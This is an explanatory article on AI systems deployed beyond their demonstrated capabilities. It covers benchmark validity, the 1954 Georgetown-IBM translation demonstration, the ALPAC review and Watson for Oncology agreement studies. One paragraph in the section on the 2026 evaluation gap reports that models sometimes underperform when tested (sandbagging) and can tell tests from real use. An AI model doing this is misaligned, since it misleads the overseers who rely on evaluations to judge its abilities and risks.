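# Overpromised AI Deployments: The Track Record and How to Detect Overestimated Capabilities

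## Why AI systems are deployed beyond what they have been shown to do

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems translate documents, monitor hospital patients, answer customers' questions, write software and help officials decide whom to investigate. Deploying such a system means using it where its output affects real people or decisions. Since the 1950s, governments and companies have repeatedly paid for or deployed AI on evidence that did not show it could do the job. That evidence has ranged from a staged translation demonstration in 1954 to test scores and vendors' figures in the 2020s.

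Capability overestimation is the belief that a system can do a task better than it actually can in the conditions where people will use it. The conditions are the most important part of this definition. Some overestimates begin with fraud, but often people draw a conclusion about one thing from good evidence about another. People also underestimate systems. Some technologies began to work after buyers had given up on them, and a badly designed test can make a capable system look weak.

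### From a demonstration to a deployment

A claim about an AI system usually goes through several steps before it reaches a customer, who can end up believing something false even if everyone involved tells the truth. Developers first show the system handling a few cases they picked. They or outside researchers then run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule for comparing systems. A sales team turns the score into a statement about what the product does, and the customer gives the product a job.

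Suppose a company builds a program that sorts tenants' letters to a city housing office into "urgent" and "routine". It sorts ten letters correctly in a demonstration. The company then tests it on 2,000 archived letters, of which the office's clerks had marked 120 urgent, and the program matches the clerks' labels on 1,900 of them, or 95%. The company advertises that the product "identifies urgent repairs with 95% accuracy", and the housing manager takes this to mean that it will catch 95 of every 100 urgent repairs. But in the test the program marked 80 of the 120 urgent letters as routine, so it caught only one in three. Its other 20 mistakes were routine letters that it marked urgent.

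The manager could have asked for a baseline, which is the simplest existing alternative that a system must beat to be worth using, such as a short formula, a human worker or current practice. Labeling every letter "routine" would have matched the clerks on 1,880 letters, or 94%. The 95% figure also comes from archived letters, which tenants wrote before any program sorted them. Once tenants learn that the word "gas" brings a plumber sooner, more of them will write it, and the figure will no longer hold.

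Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, puts the general problem in a formula, which a simpler notation can carry. Let s be a benchmark score, q the quality of a product's output and r the results at work. E(s → q) means that somebody has enough evidence, given the use they intend, to infer q from s. Then

$$E(s \to q) \text{ and } E(q \to r) \text{ do not guarantee } E(s \to r)$$

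Good evidence for each of two inferences is not enough to support the two in sequence. The conclusion of the first must also match the starting point of the second in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or someone must supply separate evidence connecting them. Broad terms hide mismatches, as when "legal tasks" describes both the questions in a benchmark and the work of a law firm. The benchmark may supply every text needed to answer a question, while the firm's lawyers have to find current law themselves. Similarly, "the model" can refer both to what the developer tested and to what the firm uses, even though the firm has added a search tool and an associate who checks the output.

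A firm can run its own trial on its own cases. Reynolds points out that such a trial may bypass the benchmark altogether, in which case the argument rests on the trial and the benchmark score adds little. Reynolds also concedes that the established theory of educational testing already accommodates these points. The paper adds a procedure for comparing the links between pieces of evidence one at a time. This matters for AI because different organisations produce the evidence and nobody observes the whole chain.

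In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) reviewed 28 deployments in education, healthcare, software and law and found that evaluators repeatedly made the same few mistakes. They treated a convenient measure as if it were the thing they cared about, treated performance with the AI's help as a lasting improvement in people's skill, or overlooked bad results for particular groups because the average was good. In the paper's hypothetical example, an employer is deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant. The vendor reports that it scores 89% on a coding test and that engineers complete work tickets 32% faster with it. Under the usual process, the employer deploys the assistant based on those figures, without checking for security flaws or considering what junior engineers will be able to do unaided a year later. Because all 28 cases were disappointments,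 they can't be used to estimate how common disappointment is.

### What a test score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things, such as personality, that they could not observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into the ability of interest, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school mathematics word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. A benchmark can lose validity if the task represents the ability poorly or the metric scores the task poorly. For instance, if a benchmark reuses questions from an exam without calculators, the examiners chose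 the numbers to make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence about problems with awkward numbers.

Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The review covers papers only up to 2024, and its percentages are rough because agreement averaged 0.524, on a scale where 1 is perfect, for a sample of 46 papers that the team reviewed twice. But coding errors would have to be very large for most of the benchmarks to have used complete real-world tasks.

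This would do little damage if people read a score only as a result on a particular test. But even AI researchers make the same mistake as the housing manager. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they mostly report a benchmark result as if it were the capability itself, so a model that scores well on mathematics problems is said to have mathematical reasoning.

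### How real progress feeds overestimation

Hype about AI often starts with a real achievement. Researchers get a machine to do something narrow that no machine had done before, and they measure the gain honestly. The gain attracts money, which attracts rivals. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by an international team of experts, a company that delays a release for more testing then risks losing customers to a less cautious one. The roboticist Hans Moravec saw similar pressure among American researchers seeking defence money in the early 1970s, who had promised too much in one proposal and felt they could not promise less in the next. Some of the money also funds further real progress, so dismissing all the promises works no better than believing them.

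Buyers struggle to judge whether a system can do what its developer claims. Developers know what data went into the system, what went wrong during development and how it performed in internal tests, but they keep much of this private, partly for legitimate reasons such as protecting intellectual property. A ministry or hospital could run its own tests, but testing takes expertise and time, which it was often hoping the system would save.

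Developers also move AI systems from tasks such as recognising speech or sorting text to judging, advising and making predictions about people. Success at these complex social tasks depends on how people behave, and the right answer is often disputed, known only later or changed by the system itself. Anyone who reads both languages can spot a bad translation, but nobody can look up whether a piece of advice was right for the person who received it. According to *Reality Check* (2025), the biggest weakness of benchmarks may be that they cannot account for how people interpret AI output and act on it.

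In 2014 the BBC found that some foreign students in Britain had sent stand-ins to take their English exams. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the exams, used voice recognition to look for cheating. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports, citing Britain's National Audit Office, that ETS classed 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39% as "questionable". The Home Office began cancelling visas even though it lacked the expertise to check the results and at that stage had asked no outside expert about them. Experts for the two sides later put the error rate at between 1% and 30%. About 12,500 people appealed their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, but only a fraction of those won by disproving the charge of cheating, so the appeals did not establish how often the software was wrong.

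### The hype cycle and the AI winters

In 1995, Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Gartner, introduced the "hype cycle", a curve showing how expectations for a technology rise and fall. Gartner sells it to help distinguish hype from what is commercially viable. The curve starts at a technology trigger, climbs to a peak of inflated expectations, drops into a trough of disillusionment, then rises along a slope of enlightenment to a plateau of productivity, where mainstream adoption begins.

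The Gartner hype cycle poorly describes what happens to most technologies. A venture capital firm's review, Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, judged that the yearly predictions had held up "not that well" and that few technologies had identifiably followed the curve. In 2024, *The Economist* traced breakthrough technologies and estimated that perhaps a fifth go from excitement through despondency to wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never climb out. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference abstract, calls the evidence mixed and describes a simulation in which expectations, media attention and technical progress feed one another. Early runs produce the overshoot, so the mechanism is at least coherent.

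Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, may be another exception. *Has the AI hype peaked?*, from the Spanish business school Esade, summarises a study that looked for the trough in venture investment, new companies, web traffic, searches and news coverage, and found growth instead. These all measure interest, and a product can attract money and attention whether or not it works. A buyer therefore learns very little about whether a product works from any position on the curve.

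AI has gone through "AI winters", periods when disappointment reduced funding and interest. The two major ones are usually dated 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000. Shortly before the first, the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British authorities that the field had failed to reach its grand objectives, and the American defence research agency cut its AI grants. The second began when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed. Companies also found that their expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules, were expensive to maintain and made absurd mistakes on unusual inputs. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) attributes the repeated swings between optimism and disappointment partly to how little anyone understands about intelligence, which leaves researchers overconfident about what remains to be done. "Winter" may be too strong a word, though. The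 historian Thomas Haigh found that membership of the main American computing society's AI group almost tripled between 1973 and 1978, supposedly the worst years of the first winter.

### What goes wrong after the sale

Raji and colleagues started from a database of more than 800 AI controversies, compiled largely by journalists, and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed and somebody reported harm. They sorted these into impossible tasks, engineering failures, post-deployment failures and communication failures. Because the collection includes only reported failures, it can't provide a failure rate, but it does show that AI systems can fail in many different ways.

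An impossible task is one where the data have no usable connection to what the system is supposed to predict, or where the necessary data do not and will not exist. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper claiming to infer "criminality" from a person's face "with no racial bias". Critics replied in an open letter that the only plausible link between appearance and crime is bias in who gets labeled a criminal, a problem that a bigger model cannot fix.

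In an engineering failure, developers build a bad system when a workable one might have been possible. In 2011, Idaho set out to calculate limits on Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. When people reported sudden drastic cuts, the state told the American Civil Liberties Union that the formula was a trade secret. A class action forced disclosure, which revealed that the formula's makers had discarded two-thirds of their historical records because of data-entry errors and nonsensical entries, then built the formula on the rest. Officials who heard appeals said they lacked the authority and expertise to question the result.

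Post-deployment failures appear only once a system meets conditions that its designers did not cover. For example, when someone asked Google's search engine what to do when having a seizure, the language model behind the answer handled negation badly and returned a list of things *not* to do. Communication failures occur when sellers misinform buyers about what a system can do. The start-up ScaleFactor raised money for AI that would replace small firms' accountants, but former employees say dozens of accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work by hand. Some customers say they got books full of errors.

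Progress in AI helps with some of these categories much more than others. Newer language models handle negation far better than the model that gave the seizure answer, but they don't fix a benefits formula that relies on corrupt records or make it possible to detect criminality from a face.

Raji and colleagues direct their argument at critics of AI as much as at its promoters. They object that much writing on AI's dangers assumes the systems work. For example, audits of hiring software check whether it selects enough people from protected groups but rarely check whether it can pick good employees. They use the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that builds on a vendor's own claims. They make the same charge against people who fear losing control of a very intelligent AI, a worry they call "extremely premature" because a system must work before it can become too capable.

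That was in June 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues report, leading systems passed professional licensing exams in law and medicine and wrote functional software from simple prompts, neither of which systems could do reliably when ChatGPT came out. The advice to ask first whether a product works is still good, but the dismissal of worries about highly capable systems has held up poorly because it assumes that "working" is one property. A product can be too unreliable for the job its buyer paid for and capable enough at something else to do serious harm. In one competition, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological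 weapons. Systems of the same generation still invented citations.

### The gap between tests and use in 2026

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the current form of this problem, in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. One cause is poor construct validity, which means that a test does not measure the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a model may use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions. Another cause is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test items or their answers, so the model can score well from memory. Most developers neither track nor disclose contamination. Even a well-built, uncontaminated test covers only the situations that its designers thought of.

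In one experiment, researchers gave language models further training to make them sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to the originals' scores, so anyone choosing between the models by score would have seen little sign of the extra errors.

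Tests can also underestimate what a system can do. In experiments, models have sometimes performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging, and it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Many models also do better with more computing power for each answer, so a test that limits computing power can underestimate their abilities. A poor score is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks an ability, which matters a good deal when that ability is dangerous. The evidence in the *International AI Safety Report* stops at December 2025, and its examples of what AI cannot yet do become outdated quickly. The gap comes mostly from how people test systems and what they disclose, and a better model does not by itself fix either.

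Gartner (2026) reports that 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents and more than 60% expect to do so within two years. It also reports that concern about generative AI has shifted from what the models can do to whether the applications are reliable and pay for themselves.

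## Machine translation from the 1954 demonstration to the 1966 review

Machine translation attracted heavy public funding in the United States after a demonstration of a system with a vocabulary of 250 items. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's New York headquarters, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English versions within seconds. IBM had built the system with Georgetown University linguists led by Léon Dostert. The next day, Plumb (1954) wrote in the *New York Times* article *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store.

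### How the 1954 system chose between "angle" and "coal"

The 250 items were stems and endings of Russian words, and six rules governed how the program combined them. The developers chose the sentences in advance, more than 60 of them, mostly on organic chemistry ("They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine"), plus about 20 on other subjects, which the journalists liked better. A favourite began "Magnitude of angle is determined by" and compared the length of an arc with its radius. Hutchins (2004) traces this sentence through the program in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*.

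The Russian for "of angle" is *ugla*. The program split it into the stem *ugl-* and the ending *-a* and looked up both. The dictionary listed two English equivalents for *ugl-*, "coal" first and "angle" second, along with the code 121. Under the rule for that code, the program checked the next entry's second code and took the first equivalent if it was 221 or the second if it was 222. The ending *-a* carried 222, so the program chose "angle". The ending also carried the code 131, which triggered a rule to look back for the code 23. The program didn't find 23, so it translated the ending as "of" and put that before "angle". The different ending in *uglya*, "of coal", would have led to "coal".

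This works because Russian has two separate words whose endings differ in this grammatical case. But the word for "angle" also means "corner", and the dictionary had room for only two equivalents per entry. The program would have printed "angle" in a sentence about the corner of a room. A third equivalent would not have helped, because "angle" and "corner" take the same Russian ending, and the rules could use only the entries next to a word. The codes also had no grammatical meaning. The number 222 meant "take the second equivalent", so anyone adding another ambiguous stem had to list its translations in an order that suited the codes already attached to the endings. The sample sentences included no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses.

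Dostert told reporters that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. But Kenny (1954) reported that in the same remarks he forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation might be an accomplished fact in important areas of several languages. Ubell (1954), in the *New York Herald Tribune*, reported Dostert's estimate that 20,000 words would need 100 rules. That was 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with about 17 times its rules. The team had tried only one size of vocabulary, so it had no data on how the number of rules would grow.

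Members of the Georgetown group always denied rigging the demonstration, and the program did generate its output from its rules. Hutchins accepts this for the chemistry sentences but concludes that the developers wrote dictionary entries and codes for the other sentences specifically for the demonstration. When Georgetown received a full research grant in 1956, its new team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it.

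### Did anyone need it?

In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had paid for about a decade of research and wanted advice on what to do next. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) begins with the demand for translation and turns to machine translation only on page 19.

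The committee could not find a shortage of translators for machine translation to relieve. It wrote, "The problem is not to meet some nonexistent need through nonexistent machine translation." In a sample of papers in *Physics Abstracts*, 76% were in English, and studies indicated that scientists could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less. The government's Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Forty-five information offices had told Congress that a lack of translators limited their work. When the committee asked them about this, nine clearly confirmed it, and seven of those attributed it to a lack of authorised posts.

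The description of machine translation as "nonexistent" depended on a strict definition. The committee counted only useful text that a computer produced without human translation or editing. Every working service it examined relied on post-editors, who corrected the computer's output, usually with the Russian original beside them.

### Carroll's test of quality

The government had no reliable way to measure the quality of a translation, so John Carroll, a Harvard psychologist on the committee, designed one. ALPAC's *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations* (1966) describes the method. Carroll took three human and three machine translations of a Russian book on cybernetics and drew 144 sentences at random from four passages. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian and 18 people who read it well rated the sentences. They saw them in random order without knowing who or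 what had translated each one, and nobody rated more than one translation of the same sentence.

Each rater first scored a sentence for intelligibility from 1 ("hopelessly unintelligible") to 9, timing the work with a stopwatch. The rater then saw the Russian original, or a careful English translation if the rater was a student, and scored how much new information it added. A lot of new information meant that the translation being tested had lost or distorted the meaning.

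The students gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. On Carroll's scale, 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea "only after considerable study". Machine sentences also took about twice as long to read and rate. However, some machine sentences scored higher than some human ones.

Carroll (1966), in a fuller paper with the same title, prints two sentences in all six versions. One is a question about what degree of automation allows us to call a mechanism an automaton. The weakest program's version began "Any/which/some/what degree/power of the automation gives", and the students needed about 25 seconds for it, against 7 for the careful human version. The other sentence means that by no means every machine counts as an automaton. The careful human translator wrote "However, each machine is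 far from being called an automaton", which the students found very clear (8.33) until they saw the correct version. One program produced "However, by far not every machine is called automatic machine", which is clumsier but closer to the meaning. Readers can therefore miss an error in a fluent translation that they would notice in a clumsy one, and the second rating was meant to catch such errors. Averaged over whole translations, however, the two ratings ranked the six versions in almost the same order.

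Judging sentences out of context probably made every translation harder to follow, and all the material came from one book. But a separate study by the American Institutes for Research, which ALPAC cites, tested comprehension of whole documents and also found a gap. In physics, comprehension was 29% lower for readers of unedited machine output than for readers of human translations. Post-editing reduced the gap to 13% in physics, but only from 25% to 23% in the earth sciences.

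### Speed and cost

The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division ran a post-edited machine translation service in Ohio that took an average of 109 days to process a document. Outside translators usually took 65 days plus 1.3 days for every 1,000 words, or about 75 days for a typical 8,000-word document. The computer processed more than 7,500 words an hour, but documents waited in queues for post-editing and then for staff to reassemble the pages with their figures and equations.

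The service cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, even before overhead and equipment. Contractors charged about $33, including overhead, and the Joint Publications Research Service charged the equivalent of $21.60.

Unedited output was much cheaper to produce, at $7.63, but it wasted readers' time. ALPAC put the trade-off into an equation:

$$S = C_H - C_M - WN(T_M - T_H)$$

Here S is the saving from machine translation per 1,000 words, C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation per 1,000 words, W is a reader's hourly cost, N is the number of readers, and T_H and T_M are the hours a reader needs for 1,000 words of each. If readers cost $10 an hour and need 0.08 hours for the human translation and 0.16 for the machine translation, the saving is 13.97 − 0.80N dollars. Machine translation then saves 37 cents with 17 readers and loses 43 cents with 18.

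The committee admitted that its cost data were incomplete, but it didn't mention a flaw in its equation. The equation uses translation costs per 1,000 Russian words but reading times per 1,000 English words, and by ALPAC's own figure 1,000 Russian words become about 1,350 English ones. Correcting for this lowers the break-even point to about 13 readers, which strengthens the case against machine translation. However, the committee supported its claim that most translations had many readers by citing an agency that routinely made 175 copies, and many copies go unread. Even by ALPAC's figures, unedited machine output was cheaper for a document that only one analyst wanted to skim.

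### The translators who tried post-editing

The committee also sent 23 translators two excerpts from the same cybernetics book, one to translate from scratch and one to post-edit from a machine translation. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks. Eight found post-editing harder than translating, eight found it easier, six found it about the same and one was in between.

Fast and slow translators had very different results, which the average does not show. The four fastest produced 34% less when they switched to post-editing, while the four slowest produced 37% more. Some of this difference would have appeared even if post-editing had no effect, because people who are unusually quick on one excerpt tend to be closer to average on the next. Still, most of the translators who found post-editing harder were in the faster half, which fits the pattern. Eleven translators said they would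 post-edit regularly for lower pay, although nearly all of them would have earned less per hour.

Computers were more useful for helping human translators than for translating on their own. At a West German military translation agency in Mannheim, a computer printed a list of a document's technical terms with their German equivalents, and a person translated the document. In a test with only four translators, each of whom worked both ways, translating with ordinary dictionaries took 66% longer on average than with the lists, and the lists cut errors by a third. ALPAC recommended developing aids of this kind and supporting linguistics as a science, without expecting it to produce practical translation soon.

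### What the review got wrong

Hutchins (1996) makes three main criticisms in *ALPAC*. The committee printed recent output from four systems beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration and invited readers to notice that the older sentences read better. The recent systems had been given an article on space biology without special preparation, and two of them were still prototypes, whereas the 1954 program was built only to translate its sample sentences. The comparison was unfair, but the committee's verdict didn't depend on it. For ratings, delays and costs, the committee compared machines with human translators doing similar work.

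Hutchins also objects to the often-repeated figure of $20 million in government spending. It included $59,000 for ALPAC itself, almost $1.4 million for linguistic research at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation, and Air Force money spent largely on computer equipment. Hutchins puts the real total nearer $12–13 million, a substantial correction that doesn't change how good or expensive the translations were.

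The last and most serious criticism is that ALPAC considered only the needs of American scientists and government agencies, almost entirely for translation from Russian into English. People in multilingual countries, international organisations and exporting companies had different needs, and the committee's finding that there was no shortage of translators did not apply to them.

### After the report

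According to Hutchins, the 1966 report ended substantial American government funding for about twenty years and convinced the public that machine translation was hopeless. But Nelson (1967) reported that the sponsoring agencies had already been losing confidence and cutting funds for four or five years, and Georgetown's project had received nothing since 1963.

The committee's forecast was more careful than its reputation suggests. It saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" but acknowledged that nobody could rule out a sudden success. It also printed the opinion of Victor Yngve, who led the research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Yngve agreed that current systems were useless without post-editing but was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, though how soon was "anybody's guess".

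Less ambitious uses came first. Hutchins recounts in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* that the US Air Force installed the Systran system in 1970, and the European Commission adopted it in 1976 to cope with its growing volume of documents. Systran probably descended from one of the four systems whose poor output ALPAC had printed. Also in 1976, a Canadian system called Meteo began translating weather reports, a subject narrow enough for the methods of the time.

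The larger change came around 1990, when researchers at IBM published results from a system that used statistics from large collections of text instead of grammatical rules. ALPAC had tested programs built from dictionaries and handwritten rules, so its tests could not show how a different method would perform with far more text and computing power. Online translation services spread in the late 1990s, and neural networks later replaced the statistical methods. In 2026 anyone with a phone can submit a Russian article on space biology and read fluent English seconds later, without a post-editor. Professional translators still check contracts and medical instructions, where an error that reads fluently can do real damage.

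## IBM Watson for Oncology and the limits of agreement studies

In February 2011, IBM's Watson computer beat Ken Jennings, the best-known champion of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM had not picked the questions, so the match was a fairer test than the 1954 translation demonstration. The next day, the company advertised that it was already exploring uses for "Watson skills" in health care, finance and law.

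*What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) reports that David Ferrucci, the scientist behind Watson, had warned colleagues to be careful what they promised. He explained that his team had built the machine to recognise word patterns and predict quiz answers, and that it might fail a second-grade reading test. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, recalled suggesting a narrow first job, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. IBM instead decided to have Watson recommend cancer treatments, a task on which good oncologists can disagree, whereas quiz questions have one known answer.

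Watson for Oncology is easy to confuse with the Oncology Expert Advisor, which the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston developed with IBM and shelved in 2016. IBM developed Watson for Oncology with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and sold it to hospitals, mostly in Asia.

### The Oncology Expert Advisor

MD Anderson wanted a tool that would read a patient's electronic records and the research literature, then recommend a treatment. Lynda Chin, who led the project, described its difficulties to the medical news site STAT for a 2017 investigation, which Scientific American also published as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Her team spent many hours training Watson to handle doctors' acronyms, shorthand and mistakes. Then the hospital switched to a new records system, and Watson could not retrieve patient data from it. According to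 a Forbes report that Best Practice AI quotes, the project also moved from one type of leukaemia to another and then to lung cancer, and planned pilots at two other hospitals never happened.

University of Texas auditors examined how MD Anderson had approved and paid for the project, but not whether the Advisor gave good advice. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reported their finding that MD Anderson had skirted procurement rules while spending $62.1 million. The trade magazine MM&M noted that the auditors offered no opinion on "the scientific basis or functional capabilities of the system". ITPro Today's *Dr. Watson gets benched at University of Texas' MD Anderson* (2017) went further than the auditors by saying that the audit "found results lacking".

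IBM replied that the Advisor's recommendations agreed with experts 90% of the time and that MD Anderson could have deployed it. The 90% figure may well be right, but a program that gives sensible advice when it has a patient's records can still be useless in a hospital where it can't access them.

### How Watson for Oncology reached a recommendation

Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson for Oncology and related products. A nurse or doctor typed in the details of a case and clicked "Ask Watson". The program then sorted treatments into green ("recommended"), orange ("for consideration") and red ("not recommended"), and attached relevant articles.

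Watson for Oncology's recommendations came from about two dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, and the program did not learn from how long patients lived. An IBM sales representative nevertheless said it could find "even new approaches" to cancer care. STAT's reporters watched three of the doctors and five IBM engineers prepare the program for bladder cancer. The group had to decide what the program should recommend when a cancer persisted after six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients, and no randomised trial had settled the question, but the doctors still had to give each option a colour rating.

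A separate search supplied the articles, which did not always support Watson's recommendation. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean breast surgeon, sometimes asked about a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Watson would recommend a taxane, a drug he normally kept for cancers that had reached them, and cite a study of patients whose cancers had. It could not show him why it had chosen the drug.

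### What an agreement study measures

IBM's main evidence for the product was concordance, the share of cases in which Watson's advice matched the decision of a hospital's tumour board, a panel of specialists who discuss cases together. At Manipal Hospitals in India, for example, Watson matched the board for 93% of 638 breast cancer patients. This showed that the program could reproduce ordinary expert practice in seconds. S. P. Somashekhar, a doctor there, said that for every case his board discussed, there were five it had no time for.

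Agreement rates depend heavily on what counts as a match. Most studies counted a case as concordant if Watson showed the board's treatment in green (recommended) or orange (for consideration). *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) lists a study of 310 Chinese lung cancer patients with 85% agreement. Watson had recommended the board's treatment for 35% of the patients and only listed it for consideration for the other 51% (the figures are rounded). A program that lists more options will match the board more often but give a doctor less help in choosing between them.

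Easy cases also dominate the average. Suppose a tumour board treats 200 patients. For 170 of them the guidelines point to one standard treatment. The other 30 are hard, perhaps because the patient is very old or the cancer has come back. A program matches the board on 168 of the routine cases and 12 of the hard ones:

$$\frac{168+12}{200} = 90\% \text{ overall, but } \frac{12}{30} = 40\% \text{ on the hard cases}$$

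The program disagrees with the board on most of the patients for whom a doctor would want a second opinion. If 8 of those 12 matches were orange, the program's first choice matched the board on only 4 of the 30 hard cases. A printed chart of standard treatments that left the hard cases blank could match the board on the same 168 patients, or 84%.

Programs not much more sophisticated than a chart have done well on this measure. Wu and colleagues report that the recommended treatment from EasyOncology, a decision tree built from guidelines, matched the board's choice for 93.6% of 1,873 German prostate cancer patients. Watson's matched for 53.2% of 201 South Korean prostate cancer patients. The hospitals and patients differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that the decision tree was better, but EasyOncology's result shows that a program can reach high agreement without unusual intelligence.

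*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) found the same concentration of disagreement in practice. Three breast cancer specialists in New Jersey reviewed cases from a set of 88 before seeing Watson's advice, and 87.9% of the time they chose a treatment Watson rated green or orange. Seven patients accounted for 59% of the disagreements. For a 77-year-old with a small tumour, Watson recommended chemotherapy and two specialists chose hormone treatment. For an 85-year-old whose cancer had reached five lymph nodes, Watson recommended hormone treatment and all three specialists chose chemotherapy. The specialists did not change their minds about these patients after seeing Watson's answers.

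The same study contains some of the best evidence in the product's favour. Oncologists who did not specialise in breast cancer chose green or orange treatments 75.5% of the time before seeing Watson's advice and 95.3% after. The specialists mostly agreed with Watson, so its advice probably moved the others closer to specialist practice. But the study scored choices by Watson's own colours, so a doctor who followed bad advice on one of the seven disputed patients would have counted as improving. Its co-authors included employees of IBM and its partner Cota.

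### Who enters the case, and who lives longer

In *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021) pooled nine studies, seven of which either used no blinding or did not describe any. They judged that this would not affect the results, which is hard to accept. In one Chinese case they describe, Watson ruled out a chemotherapy combination because of a single poor kidney test. The board repeated the test a week later, got a better result and gave the drugs. Whether such a case counts as a match depends on which test result someone enters, and a person who knows the board's decision can easily favour the result that reproduces it. Doctors who see Watson's answer first can also shift their own decisions towards it. At a hospital in Mongolia with no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson nearly 100% of the time. They may have been right to, but their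 agreement does not show that Watson's recommendations were correct.

Researchers can also raise the agreement rate by excluding patients. A Chinese lung cancer study began with 182 patients, dropped 33 whose cases Watson did not support, and reported 65.8% agreement on the remaining 149. Counting those 33 as failures lowers the rate to 54%.

Even in an honest, blinded study, agreement between Watson and doctors doesn't show whether patients do better. In *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) looked for a link between agreement and survival in 235 stomach cancer patients in Qingdao. Two senior physicians who did not know the actual treatments entered the cases into Watson. Patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived for 30.0 months on average, compared with 16.4 for the others, and a difference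 remained after the researchers adjusted for cancer stage.

However, the patients' own doctors had chosen all the treatments without Watson. Of the 107 patients whose treatment did not match, 55 had received a drug combination called SOX, which Watson did not offer and which Tian and colleagues describe as similarly safe and effective. Much of the gap is therefore more likely due to differences between the patients than to Watson's superior judgement. To find out whether the program helped, a hospital would have had to assign patients at random to care with or without it. IBM had run no clinical trial by September 2017, when more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use the program.

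Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at IBM's Watson Health division, defended this by asking whether anyone had run a randomised trial of parachutes. The analogy is weak because a paratrooper has no substitute for a parachute, but most of Watson's patients already had an oncologist.

Agreement studies can also underestimate a program, because they count any disagreement with the board as the program's error, even if its treatment was the better one.

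### Why the rates varied so much

The hospitals abroad were doing a kind of external validation, which means testing a finished system on data from a place that played no part in building it. Their results depended heavily on the place and the cancer. The meta-analysis covered 2,463 patients in nine studies. Its headline agreement figure of 81.5% comes from eight of those studies, with 1,807 patients, and counts orange options as matches. (The paper's counts by cancer stage add up to 84%, but the difference is too small to matter here.) Agreement across all nine studies was 52.7% when only green recommendations counted as matches.

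Wu and colleagues found 26 studies of Watson for Oncology and report that its agreement with doctors ranged from 23.2% to 95.83%. The lower figure comes from 95 breast cancer patients in South Korea, and the higher one from a Chinese study in which Watson matched doctors on 23 of 24 ovarian cancers. The review's table shows that in the same Chinese study, Watson matched doctors on only 5 of 42 stomach cancers, or 11.9%. The true range is therefore wider than the stated one, and this single study covers nearly all of it.

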